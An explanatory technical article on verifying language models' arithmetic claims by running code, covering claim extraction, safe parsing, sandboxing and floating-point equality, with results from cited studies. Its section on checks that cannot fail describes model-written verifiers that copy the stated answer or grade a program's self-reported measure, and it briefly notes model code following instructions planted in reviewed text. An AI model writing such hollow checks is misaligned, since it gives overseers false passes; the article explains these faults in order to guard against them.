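# Checking a language model's arithmetic by running code: rounding, equality tests and the limits of a pass

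## What is being checked, and why run code

Some of the numbers language models write are results of calculations that anyone could repeat. If a model writes "3.2 million × 1.4 is 4.5 million", one line of code can recompute the product. Checking such claims automatically is a small part of verifying what language models write. It relies mostly on ordinary programming and on the conventions people follow when they round, convert and report figures.

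Suppose a user gives a model the annual report of a bus company and asks what fare income would be if the company raised fares by 10% and lost 5% of its passengers. The model replies:

> Last year the company carried 3.2 million passengers at an average fare of £1.40, which brought in £4.5 million. Passenger numbers were up 6.7% on the year before. The company runs 84 buses. With the higher fares and fewer passengers, fare income would be £4.7 million.

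The £4.5 million is the easiest figure to check because both operands, the numbers that go into the calculation, are in the same sentence. Their product is £4.48 million, which rounds to £4.5 million. Code can check this arithmetic, but it can't determine from the sentence whether the company really carried 3.2 million passengers.

The 6.7% is also the result of a calculation, but the answer leaves out the previous year's passenger count, which is in a table in the annual report. If the table gives 3.0 million, the growth is 0.2 divided by 3.0, or 6.67%, which rounds to the claimed 6.7%. The checker therefore needs the table and has to pick the right cells from it. The claims about this figure and the £4.5 million are both arithmetic claims, which state that one number follows from others by calculation.

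The figure of 84 buses involves no calculation. If the annual report is available, a program can find the fleet size in it and compare that with the model's figure, which tests whether the model copied correctly. If the model recalled the figure from its training, running code on the answer will not help.

The £4.7 million is the answer to the user's question. If the question came from a test set, the set's makers will have stored a reference answer, the one they take as correct, which here would be £4.68 million. Code can compare the two without examining how the model got there. This is convenient for grading and catches mistakes that a check of the individual sums would miss. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. One of the paper's examples is to find how much food three German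 Shepherds and two bulldogs need in a week, if each German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms a day and each bulldog eats 3. One model wrote 5 × 7 = 35, 3 × 7 = 21 and 35 + 21 = 56. All three sums are right, but the model did not multiply by the number of dogs, and the reference answer is 147. Cobbe and colleagues also note that some solutions reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning.

### The steps of a check

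A check is code that recomputes a claimed number and compares the result with the claim. A check of the bus company's fare income would go as follows.

1. Extract the claim from the text: the operands 3.2 million and £1.40, and the stated result £4.5 million.
2. Translate it into an expression that a computer can run, `3200000 * 1.40`, with 4,500,000 as the value to test.
3. Compute the expression, which gives 4,480,000.
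4. Compare the two values. The text gives the income to the nearest £100,000, and 4,480,000 rounds to 4,500,000 at that precision.
5. Report a verdict.

Computing the result is the most dependable of these steps, and most of the difficulty is in the steps before and after it. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) followed nearly the same steps on GSM8K. It extracted the formulas with regular expressions (patterns for matching text), evaluated them with SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and verified that the results were numerically close to the values in the data. Extraction was easy because the dataset already marks its formulas. Ordinary prose has no such marks, and a sentence like "passenger numbers were up 6.7%" doesn't contain an equals sign.

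The checker returns one of three verdicts: pass, fail or not checkable. It needs the third because it often lacks something required for the check. Without the annual report, for example, it has no grounds to pass or fail the 6.7%. Coverage is the share of all claims that receive a pass or fail, so claims the extraction step missed also lower coverage.

A checker can also reject a correct claim (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance). A program that required exact equality would make a false rejection here, since 4,480,000 is not 4,500,000. A program that allowed any difference up to 10% would make a false acceptance if the claimed fare income were £4.8 million. Estimating how often each error happens requires a sample of claims labelled by hand.

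A checker's error rate should be read together with the number of claims it gives a verdict on. Suppose an answer contains ten arithmetic claims. One checker gives a verdict on three of them and is right each time, while another gives a verdict on nine and is wrong once. The first makes fewer errors but leaves seven claims unchecked. Which is better depends on what happens to the claims without a verdict, such as whether a person reads them.

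### Checking a text and calculating with code

Code can be used in two ways. In a check, the model writes its answer first, and a program then computes a second value to compare with it. Alternatively, the model can write a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, and an interpreter (the software that runs the program) supplies the number. This second method produces only one value, so there is nothing to compare it with.

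Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, compared correcting the arithmetic in a model's prose with having the model write code. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. It solved 63.1% of the GSM8K test problems when it reasoned in prose, 65.4% when an external calculator corrected the equations in that prose, and 71.6% when it wrote programs and Python ran them. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, it scored 45.3% with or without the calculator and 54.1% with programs. Chen and colleagues think the calculator helped so little mainly because its rigid processing of the text missed many of the calculations. Some of the gap may also come from the program format, since writing a program makes a model name each quantity and set out the steps in order.

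Even if a model always calculates with code, its figures still need checking. The model may round the interpreter's result or attach it to the wrong quantity when it writes its answer, and it may add other figures without running anything. The program may also be the wrong one for the problem, and as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, "an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program".

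The practice is older than today's chatbots. The solutions in GSM8K contain calculator annotations. For example, "48/2 =" is followed by 48/2=24 between double angle brackets. Hard-coded rules and a fine-tuned language model produced these annotations. Cobbe and colleagues judged them very unlikely to be wrong, though the method quite often skipped lines it could have annotated. A model trained on such text learns to write the annotations. Whenever it wrote a well-formed one during testing, Python evaluated the expression, and the result replaced the digits the model would have written. If the evaluation failed or took too long, the model's own digits were kept.

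A year later, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) handed the whole calculation to the interpreter. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), they had Codex write its reasoning steps as Python code, much as in Program of Thoughts. This solved 72.0% of GSM8K, against 65.6% for reasoning in prose. When they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, programs solved 61.2% and prose only 23.1%. They then compared the prose solutions for the original and altered versions of 25 questions. In 16 of them the wording of the reasoning was almost unchanged, which suggests that arithmetic was the main cause of the drop, though 25 questions is a small sample. On the original GSM8K, the programs still got 28% of the problems wrong even though Python did the arithmetic, so most of those errors must lie in how the model set up the problem.

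*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces present-day agents, which write code, run it and act on the results, back to both methods. In 2026 the large providers all offer developers a tool for running code, but a model given the tool does not necessarily use it for every sum. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude runs code for non-trivial mathematics, such as large numbers or many steps, and answers directly for simple arithmetic and simple unit conversions. Google Cloud's *Code execution* leaves the decision to the model once a developer has added the tool. The examples in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* either instruct the model to use Python or set an option that requires a tool call. A developer who wants code run for a particular calculation therefore does best to ask for it. A model might produce a figure like the £4.5 million in the bus company's answer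 without running any code, and a reader of the finished text could not tell.

### Why rereading is a weaker test

A simpler option is to ask the model to check its own arithmetic. This needs no extraction code and works on any sentence. However, the model sees the wrong result before checking it, and may judge it without calculating a second value. A code check computes the value without using the stated result. It also gives the same value each time it runs the same expression, whereas a model's verdict may change from one reading to the next.

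In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how models judge sums they can do. They wrote eight templates for very short word problems, each adding two single-digit numbers to get a two-digit total. Every problem came with a worked solution containing an equation and a final answer, and the model had to complete a statement on whether the solution was valid. The researchers planted errors in some solutions. Some had a wrong equation (5 + 8 = 16, followed by "Jane has 13 apples"), some had only a wrong final answer, and some had the same wrong number in both places. Each faulty solution had a correct twin, and a model scored only if it judged both correctly.

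The four models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly, averaged over the templates.

| Model | Error in the equation only | Error in the final answer only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
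| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

Tossing a coin for each solution would get 25% of the pairs right, so three of the four models did worse than chance in the last column. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for example, had a strong tendency to call the faulty solutions valid. But when the researchers had the models complete the equations themselves, all four gave the correct sum every time. The mathematics-tuned Qwen model caught nearly every error that left two numbers in disagreement, but almost none when the numbers agreed.

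To explain this, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the models' internal components. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. In the middle layers, the researchers found what they called consistency heads, which respond when the digits of the equation's result match those of the final answer. They could read the correct sum from the models' internal states mainly in the upper layers, after most of this matching had taken place. The models were comparing the two printed numbers with each other, and they calculated the sum too late to use it in the check.

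An intervention supports this account. The researchers took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's internal state from layer 22, which contains the correct sum, and added it to layer 1. Accuracy on the repeated errors improved by around 81%, with no marked loss on solutions where only the equation was wrong. The same change also helped Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini considerably. This is better evidence than the scores alone because it shows that the model could already compute the result but lacked access to it.

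Repeated errors matter in practice because real mistakes usually take this form. A model that gets a subtotal wrong will normally use it again in the next sentence, so the text is still internally consistent.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the models of late 2026, and the percentages almost certainly do not carry over. The study covered only small models and one kind of addition, and Bertolazzi and colleagues leave larger models to future work. The errors were planted in templates, so the models were not reviewing their own text. Perhaps most importantly, the models had to give their verdict in the next word, without working anything out first. A current model that reasons at length before answering can redo the sum in writing, and it would be surprising if it missed the error in 5 + 8 = 16. The study does not show how often such models err on harder calculations.

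The result's distinction between judging whether numbers agree and recomputing them seems likely to last. A reviewing model may do either, and a reader can't tell which from its verdict alone. One way to remove the doubt is to have the model write out the expression behind each figure and have an interpreter evaluate it. The model's task is then to turn a sentence into code, which a person can inspect.

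## Turning a sentence into an executable check

The bus company's answer contains no equations, so the sentence containing the £4.5 million has to become an expression with known operands before a program can test the figure. A mistake at this stage produces a wrong verdict, even if the arithmetic that follows is exact.

### Finding the claims and cleaning up the notation

A checker first has to decide which numbers are the results of calculations. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *FacTool*, described a system for finding factual errors in chatbot answers. For mathematics, they defined a claim as an arithmetic operation between known real numbers, together with the answer the text gives. This definition includes the fare income but excludes the 84 buses and any equation with an unknown. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, instead gave Skepthical,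 their AI reviewer of scientific papers, a fixed list of eleven kinds of numerical statement to look for, such as table-row totals, ratios, differences and percentages that should add up to 100. A fixed list is easier to test, but it misses other claims, such as those about compound growth.

In ordinary prose, words like "total", "average", "per" and "up" often mark a calculation. Strings such as "24/7" and "2019-2023" look like arithmetic but aren't.

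Next, the checker rewrites the notation so that a program can use it. It should save the original wording first, because rewriting removes the currency and sometimes the number of printed digits, and later steps need both.

| As printed | For the program | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200,000 | `3200000` | In many countries the comma is a decimal sign, so "3,2" means 3.2, not 32 |
| £1.40 | `1.40` | The unit disappears unless the program stores it elsewhere |
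| 6 × 7, 42 ÷ 6 | `6 * 7`, `42 / 6` | Some texts use the letter x as a multiplication sign |
| 3.2 × 10^6 | `3.2e6` | In Python, `^` does not mean "to the power of", and `10^6` gives 12 |
| `\frac{1+2}{3}` | `(1+2)/(3)` | Without the added brackets, this becomes 1 + 2/3 |

The last row is LaTeX, a typesetting notation that models often use for formulas. SymPy, the mathematics library that Calc-X used, can parse it, but the developers call this feature experimental. According to SymPy's *Parsing*, the default LaTeX parser reads the incomplete expression "x -" as x, without a warning. If an extraction step cut off "45 - 9" after the minus sign, the checker might use 45 instead. SymPy's newer LaTeX parser suits a checker better because it raises an error for incomplete expressions.

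SymPy's parser for ordinary expressions also has defaults that suit mathematics better than prose. It reads "5!" as 5 factorial, or 120, and "0.2[1]" as the repeating decimal 0.2111… In a chatbot's answer, "5!" is more likely to be the number 5 at the end of an exclamation, and "0.2[1]" is more likely to be 0.2 followed by a reference mark.

### Splitting chains and resolving words

Models often write several equalities in a row. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example "remaining = 50 - 12 = 38". A program can split this at the equals signs and compare neighbouring parts. The name "remaining" has no value to compare, so the program only checks that 50 - 12 = 38.

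A running total such as "5 × 7 = 35 + 21 = 56" is bad notation, since 5 × 7 is not 35 + 21, but most readers will see two correct calculations. If the purpose is to judge the arithmetic, the checker should extract 5 × 7 = 35 and 35 + 21 = 56 separately. Long sums, however, should not be split. A pattern that matches two numbers, an operator and a result will find "3 + 2 = 10" inside "5 + 3 + 2 = 10" and fail a correct claim, unless it also checks what comes before the 3.

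Some operations appear only as words. "Doubled" means multiplied by 2, and "a third more" means multiplied by 4/3. The program also has to find the number that the word applies to. "Passenger numbers rose by a third to 3.2 million" implies an earlier figure of 2.4 million, and if no source gives that figure, the program can't check the claim.

A word like "doubled" also has no digits to show how precise it is meant to be. If passenger numbers went from 1.6 million to 3.1 million, they grew by a factor of 1.94, and whoever builds the checker has to decide in advance whether that counts as doubling.

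### The claim record

Once the checker has resolved these points, it can store each claim in a fixed form. The table shows the records for the fare income claim and for the claim that passenger numbers "rose by a third, from 2.4 million to 3.2 million".

| Field | Fare income | Rise in passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | 3,200,000 and 1.40 | 2,400,000 and 1/3 |
| Operation | first × second | first × (1 + second) |
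| Stated result | 4,500,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Unit | pounds | passengers |
| Printed precision | 100,000 | 100,000 |

It helps to store the passage too. Zubeldia and colleagues have their extracting models quote at least eight consecutive words containing the number, and give the number exactly as printed. A program can then search the document for the quotation, which guards against claims the extracting model made up.

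A developer who controls how the answer is produced can avoid much of this work. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposed that models output each number tied to a structured claim. The software that displays the answer then checks the numbers and marks only those that pass as verified. A finished text from elsewhere has no such claims attached, so the checker has to build the records itself.

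### One printed equation in Python

Python's built-in function `eval` would compute a string such as `3200000 * 1.40` directly, but it would also run any other code in the string. According to Real Python's *Python's eval()*, the function parses the expression, compiles it, runs it and returns the result. The code below also parses the expression, but instead of compiling and running it, it goes through the parsed pieces one by one and accepts only numbers, minus signs and the four basic operations.

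```python
import ast
import operator
from fractions import Fraction

OPERATIONS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
              ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}
SYMBOLS = str.maketrans({"×": "*", "÷": "/", "−": "-",
                         ",": None, "£": None, "$": None})

def evaluate(text):
    text = text.strip()

    def walk(node):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
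            return Fraction(ast.get_source_segment(text, node))
        if isinstance(node, ast.UnaryOp) and isinstance(node.op, ast.USub):
            return -walk(node.operand)
        if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATIONS:
            return OPERATIONS[type(node.op)](walk(node.left), walk(node.right))
        raise ValueError("not plain arithmetic")

    return walk(ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body)

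def read_equation(equation):
    try:
        left, right = equation.translate(SYMBOLS).split("=")
        return evaluate(left), evaluate(right)
    except (SyntaxError, ValueError, ZeroDivisionError):
        return None    # not checkable
```

Given "3,200,000 × £1.40 = £4,480,000", `read_equation` returns 4,480,000 as both the computed value and the stated one. It uses fractions because they store decimals exactly. A separate step decides whether the two values count as equal. The function returns `None` for "five times three = 15" and for a string that contains a command to delete a file. It also returns `None` for a chain with two equals signs, so a chain has to be split into single equations first.

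Astral's *suspicious-eval-usage (S307)*, a rule in a Python code checker, recommends `ast.literal_eval` instead of `eval`. `ast.literal_eval` can safely read a single number, but it rejects multiplication, so a check that computes a product needs other code as well.

### Pattern matching or code written by a model

Pattern matching is very reliable when the format never changes. *Moxia* (2026) used it on 20,000 sums phrased like "What is X plus Y?" and passed the matched expressions to SymPy. All 20,000 results were right, and the run took 21.6 seconds on an ordinary processor.

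Worked solutions in prose are harder to turn into executable checks. Before training a model on its own GSM8K solutions, Zhang filtered them by searching each one for equations with two numbers and one operator. This missed phrases such as "five times three". In a comparison run that trained on every solution with a correct final answer, the search found no equations in 20.9% of those solutions in the fifth round. Broader patterns, which also covered dollar amounts and percentages, extracted about 15% more expressions.

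Zhang's filter passed any solution in which it found no equation. In one round, the arithmetic check passed 84.7% of the solutions, and about a quarter of those had no arithmetic the program could read. Zhang points out that this default avoids false rejections. That may be acceptable for selecting training data, but a person who sees "pass" will assume that the program checked the arithmetic.

Marking unreadable text as incorrect is no better than marking it as correct, since both treat a limit of the parser as a fact about the answer. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) mostly counted answers to a set of competition problems as incorrect when its parser could not read them. For a comparison involving reasoning length, the researchers changed the prompt to get readable answers, because parsing failures could have distorted the result. A checker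 should report unreadable text as not checkable.

A pattern can also match and still give the wrong reading. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) compared pattern-based code with language models as judges of 97 simulated calls handled by voice agents. The code misread spoken postal codes and confused the number of instalments with the length of the term. The models missed a clause in one place and gave a verdict that contradicted their quoted evidence in another. Two models each agreed with the code in 96 of 97 cases on whether the right changes had been made to the accounts. The model that judged assertions about what was said agreed with the code on only 76 of 88.

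A language model can read number words, work out what "that figure" refers to and gather operands from different sentences. But its code may run without an error and still compute something other than what the text describes. *ORSMT* (2026) measured this on optimisation problems, which ask for the best plan within stated limits. Models wrote each problem mathematically and then as code in the same response. Of the 951 pairs that allowed a full comparison, 546 had code that added at least one restriction the mathematical version did not imply, and 415 had code that left out at least one restriction from the mathematical version. These problems have many more parts than a product of two numbers, so such errors should be much rarer in simple arithmetic.

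The model also needs a way to decline. *MatheMagic* (2025), which had a model turn written reasoning into a Python function, allowed "UNKNOWN" as a reply. Without an option like this, a model that can't find an operand may invent one.

Skepthical instead uses models to read the claims and fixed code to calculate. Two models from different companies separately list the numerical statements in a paper, and a program keeps only those for which both lists give the same quoted passage, kind of check and printed number. A third model then receives the passage and the kind of check, but not the number, and has to identify the number printed there. If its answer matches, one of eleven fixed Python functions does the arithmetic. Statements that only one of the first two models found go on a list of unverified items.

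This strictness may reduce coverage. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in real papers, and Skepthical found 80.0% of the numerical ones in 15 astrophysics papers. Claude Code, an agent that wrote its own scripts under the same operating instructions, found 91.1%. On machine-learning papers, Skepthical found 91.1% and Claude Code 86.7%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is only a rough guide to how well fixed functions work, because Skepthical also uses a model to search the whole paper for numerical errors that the functions miss.

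For most checkers, it makes sense to try patterns first and send the remaining sentences to a model. Patterns take little compute and always give the same result for the same sentence, and using them first leaves less model-written code for a person to inspect.

### When no equation is printed

Suppose a model writes that something growing at 30% a year takes about 2.53 years to double. The example comes from *GPT-4 with Calc*, a project by GitHub's research group GitHub Next. The model's sentence contains a growth rate, a result and the word "double", but no calculation, so the checker has to supply one.

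After t years, the quantity has grown by a factor of 1.3 to the power t. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives t = ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.64 years, so the claim fails. Putting the stated figure back into the formula confirms it, because after 2.53 years the quantity has grown by a factor of only 1.94. (The parser above would need a logarithm function added to its list of permitted operations.)

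The verdict now depends on a formula that the model never wrote. If growth were continuous at a rate of 30%, the doubling time would be ln 2 / 0.3, or 2.31 years. If each year added 30% of the original amount, it would be 3.33 years. No reading gives 2.53, so the checker is right to reject it. But if the model had written 2.31, the checker could have rejected a figure that is correct for continuous growth. The checker should therefore report the formula it used along with the verdict.

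GitHub Next had GPT-4 generate the formula. The prompt contained the question and an instruction to write relevant definitions and calculations as code instead of answering. After an interpreter ran the code, GPT-4 received the question again, with the code and its results, and wrote the answer, which was now 2.64. GitHub (2023) released a technical report on the method that May. The method was meant to produce better answers, but generating and running the code would also work in a check, because the model writes the formula without seeing the 2.53.

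*Evaluating "GPT4 Equipped with Numeric Calculation"* reports the project's own tests of an early private version of GPT-4. The model got about half of 153 bare calculations wrong without code. When it used code, 150 answers were exactly right and three were off in the last digit. In two of those three, GPT-4 rounded a correct result wrongly when writing the answer. In the third, the code used 2.71828 for the constant e instead of a library's full-precision value, a mistake a checker can easily make too.

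The gain was smaller on 2,303 children's word problems, where failures fell from 253 to 145. In one problem, Andrew's four friends each bring four slices of pizza. GPT-4 answered 20 with or without code, because it counted Andrew as a fifth person.

FacTool, published two months after GitHub's report, starts from a finished answer. It first prompts ChatGPT to list every calculation in the answer with its stated result. It then prompts a model to turn each pair into a line of Python that prints True or False. For "30 / 3 = 10", the line is `print(round(30/3, 7) == 10)`. The first prompt covers only calculations that appear in the answer, so FacTool would probably have skipped the doubling time.

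Chern and colleagues tested FacTool on 100 ChatGPT solutions to GSM-Hard, the large-number version of GSM8K from the PAL paper. ChatGPT extracted 284 claims from these solutions, of which 246 were right and 38 wrong. The published rates imply that, with GPT-4 writing the code, FacTool rejected all 38 wrong claims and passed 241 of the 246 right ones. Its accuracy was 98.2%, compared with 92.6% when GPT-4 judged the claims itself after seeing three worked examples. One of the false rejections was 60444034 / 12 = 5037002.83, where the code compared a rounded figure with an almost unrounded one. These figures exclude calculations that ChatGPT failed to extract, so they measure the code-writing, not the search for claims.

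### Checks that cannot fail

FacTool's second prompt shows the stated result to the model that writes the code. This does little harm when the calculation is "30 / 3". When the model has to supply the formula, it may copy the result instead:

```python
def check(growth_rate, stated):
    doubling_time = 2.53    # copied from the answer
    return abs(doubling_time - stated) < 0.005
```

This function runs without errors and passes the wrong claim. Real verifiers have had less obvious versions of the same fault. In *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), a system that improves verifiers step by step, one of the starting verifiers compared the final answer with numbers near the end of the same response, where the final answer usually appears. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-simulation task whose verifier graded an error measure that the submitted program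 reported about itself. The verifier should have recomputed the measure from the program's output.

A check can also miss errors if its tolerance is too wide or its error handling turns a crash into a pass. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which models write verifiers, forbids verifiers that always return the same verdict and any error handling that hides a failed judgment.

A check that does a real calculation can still repeat the answer's mistake. For the pizza problem, a model might write `5 * 4 == 20`, which is true but confirms the wrong answer. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined failed submissions from agents that wrote and tested their own engineering simulations. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the calculations used to test it shared an unvalidated assumption or error. Kimi K3, for instance, misread a material parameter and used the same reading in its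 expected results. Only 11 cases had overly loose tests.

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) calls this a correlated oracle, where an oracle is whatever supplies the expected result in a test. Its example is a program that talks to a payment service and was tested against an imitation of that service written by the same author and model. Both were written to handle a reply format that the real service did not use. The first test against the service's own test system revealed the error.

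The checker should hide the stated result from the code's writer so that the writer can't copy it. The checker should replace the number with a placeholder everywhere it appears, including in later sentences, and leave the unit and the name of the quantity in place. The result sometimes shows which calculation the author meant, so without it the writer may compute a different but reasonable quantity. If the sentence is ambiguous, the checker should therefore review a mismatch before reporting a failure.

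A second model can help catch shared assumptions, preferably if it comes from a different family and sees the original question. Two models may still misread an unclear sentence in the same way, so their agreement is only moderate evidence. Agreement between models can also expose errors in the reference. In a case from *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, the reference program had produced the expected answers, so comparing it with them could never reveal an error. The error was found when three models produced identical logs that differed from the reference.

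The easiest way to test a check is to alter the claim and run the check again. A check that passes 2.64 years should fail 2.67. A change of a few units in the last printed digit works better than a large one, since even a very loose check would reject 264. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to computer-checked proofs. It replaces the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still passes. If it does, the proof did not depend on the statement.

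To catch the fault in the function above, the checker should change the operands as well as the stated result, because the function would correctly reject a result of 2.67. With growth of 40%, the doubling time should fall to 2.06 years, but the function's value stays at 2.53. Neither change exposes an assumption that the check shares with the answer. The pizza check rejects 21 slices, and its value changes if each friend brings five. Yet it still accepts 20, an error that can be found only by reading the question afresh.

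A check also needs to be tested on correct claims in forms its writer did not anticipate. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that models often tested their verifiers only on solutions they were already built to accept, and so missed restrictions in the verifiers that the task did not justify. For the fare income, the test cases might include "£4.48 million", "4,480,000 pounds" and "£4.5m".

### Running the code safely

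The restricted parser can't delete files or open a network connection, but a short string can still overload it. For example, it would try to build a whole number with a billion digits from `1e999999999`. It therefore needs limits on input length, exponent size and running time.

SymPy needs more care because its documentation warns that `parse_expr` uses `eval` and is unsuitable for unsanitised input, meaning text that no earlier step has restricted to safe content. SymPy's source code has the same warning for `sympify`, which both Zhang and *Moxia* used. Using `sympify` is acceptable as long as a strict pattern lets only digits and operators through, but a developer who later loosens the pattern to catch more claims may also let code through.

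Python written by a model should always be treated as untrusted, because the model may make a harmful mistake or follow instructions planted in the text under review. The code should run in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system, with no access to the network or passwords and only the files it needs. It also needs limits on memory and time, and a few seconds is enough for most arithmetic. Running the code in a separate process with a time limit keeps a crash or an endless loop from stopping the checker, but an ordinary process can still read and delete files.

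If the code crashes or runs out of time, the claim is not checkable, and the checker should record why. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to predict the result of any line Python can't run, and the program continues with that value. This lets programs include steps that ordinary code can't do, such as deciding whether a remark is sarcastic. In an arithmetic check, it would replace the computed value with a model's guess, and the verdict would look the same as one based on a real calculation.

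## Floating-point numbers and tests for equality

After computing a value, a checker has to decide whether it equals the one in the text. Python's equality test, `==`, often gives the wrong answer here, because most programs store decimals only approximately. The `read_equation` function above avoids the problem by using fractions. Python code written by a model usually doesn't use fractions, and neither do most published graders.

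### Why 0.1 + 0.2 is not 0.3

A floating-point number, or float, is a computer's usual way of approximating a real number, using a fixed number of binary digits (53 in Python). A fraction in lowest terms has a finite binary form only if its denominator is a power of two. So 0.625, which is 5/8, is stored exactly. The binary form of 0.1, which is 1/10, repeats forever, as 1/3 does in decimal, so the computer stores the nearest float. Python's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* gives this number as 3602879701896397 / 2^55, which is slightly more than a tenth.

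To 20 decimal places, the stored values are:

| Written | Stored |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10000000000000000555 |
| 0.2 | 0.20000000000000001110 |
| 0.3 | 0.29999999999999998890 |

The stored values of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.30000000000000001665. This is exactly halfway between the stored 0.3 and the next float above it, 0.30000000000000004441. The hardware breaks such ties by choosing the number whose last binary digit is 0, which here is the upper one. Python therefore prints the sum as 0.30000000000000004, and `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false.

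Printing the operands doesn't reveal the problem, because Python displays the shortest decimal that converts back to the same stored number. Many equality tests also succeed by luck. The float for 1.40 is slightly too small, yet `3200000 * 1.40 == 4480000` is true, because the error in the product is less than half the gap between neighbouring floats and rounding removes it. A developer might try several such examples before a test rejects a correct answer.

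Python's documentation puts floating-point error at no more than about 1 part in 2^53 per operation on most machines, or roughly 10^-16, and advises programmers not to be "unduly wary" of floats. Few figures in a chatbot's answer have more than seven or eight digits, so apart from exact equality tests, the error matters mainly when a value lies on a rounding boundary, a number has too many digits to store, or a calculation magnifies the error.

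### Where small errors change a verdict

Suppose four bus tickets cost £10.70 in total and a model gives the average price as £2.68. The exact average is £2.675, which most people would round up. But `round(10.70 / 4, 2)` gives 2.67, so a checker that used it would reject the claim. The float nearest to 2.675 is 2.67499999999999982…, which Python correctly rounds down. With the decimal type described below, 2.675 is an exact tie, and Python's default rule of rounding ties to an even last digit gives 2.68.

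With large whole numbers, an equality test can instead accept wrong answers. Floats can represent every whole number up to 2^53, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. Above that they skip every second one, and the gaps keep doubling as the numbers grow. The product 123,456,789 × 987,654,321 is 121,932,631,112,635,269. If a model's answer ends in 270 instead of 269, a comparison of floats will pass it, because both numbers round to 121,932,631,112,635,264.

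Python's built-in integers are exact at any size, but some operations convert them to floats. The `/` operator does so even when the division has no remainder, so `9007199254740993 / 1 == 9007199254740993` is false. The function `math.pow` also converts its arguments to floats, and Python's *math* documentation recommends the `**` operator for exact integer powers.

Subtracting nearly equal numbers magnifies existing errors. Goldberg (1991), in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, shows this with decimal arithmetic that keeps three significant digits. He calculates b² − 4ac, part of the quadratic formula, with b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28. The exact values of b² and 4ac are 11.1556 and 11.1264, which differ by 0.0292. Rounded to three digits, they become 11.2 and 11.1, which differ by 0.1, more than three times the right answer. The subtraction itself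 is exact, but it removes the digits on which the two numbers agree and leaves mostly rounding error.

Ordinary floats keep far more digits, but the same thing happens when the operands are large enough. If a company's income rises from £1,000,000,000.00 to £1,000,000,000.10, Python calculates the rise as 0.10000002384185791. The relative error is now about 2 in 10 million, which exceeds the default tolerance of `math.isclose`, Python's test for approximate equality. Goldberg calls cancellation benign when the operands contain no rounding error, and amounts in whole pence meet that condition.

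Floating-point sums can depend on the order of addition. `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Python's documentation has a more extreme example, with six numbers as large as 143 trillion that almost cancel out. Their exact total is about 8.04 × 10^-13, but adding them one at a time gives −0.00516, which has the wrong sign and no correct digits. `math.fsum` keeps track of the lost digits and rounds only once, at the end.

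The built-in `sum` has used a more accurate method for floats since Python 3.12, so `sum([0.1] * 10) == 1.0` is true in current versions and false in older ones. Upgrading Python can therefore change a checker's verdict. A checker that adds up prices shouldn't use floats.

### Choosing a number type

Python has exact types for most of the arithmetic that appears in prose.

| Type | What it does exactly | Main limit | Good for |
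|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | Addition, subtraction and multiplication of whole numbers of any size | No fractions | Counts, years, money in pence |
| `Decimal("0.10")` | Stores decimals as printed | Rounds results to 28 digits by default | Prices and totals |
| `Fraction("0.10")` | All four basic operations | No exact roots or logarithms | Averages, ratios, percentages |
| High-precision float | Nothing in general, but the error can be very small | Someone has to choose the number of digits | Roots, logarithms, compound growth |

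The quotation marks in `Decimal("0.1")` make the value exactly a tenth, whereas `Decimal(0.1)` first creates the float and then copies its error, giving 0.1000000000000000055… The checker should pass the printed digits to `Decimal` or `Fraction` as text, without first converting them to a float. Python's *decimal* describes a setting, the `FloatOperation` trap, that raises an error when a program accidentally creates a `Decimal` from a float. `Fraction` has no such protection, and adding a float to a fraction gives a float with no warning.

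`Decimal` is not exact for every division. Dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying the result by 3 gives 0.9999999999999999999999999999, which is not equal to 1. `Fraction` gives exactly 1 because it stores one third as a numerator and a denominator. `Fraction` is probably the best default for a checker, since most claims in ordinary text use only the four basic operations.

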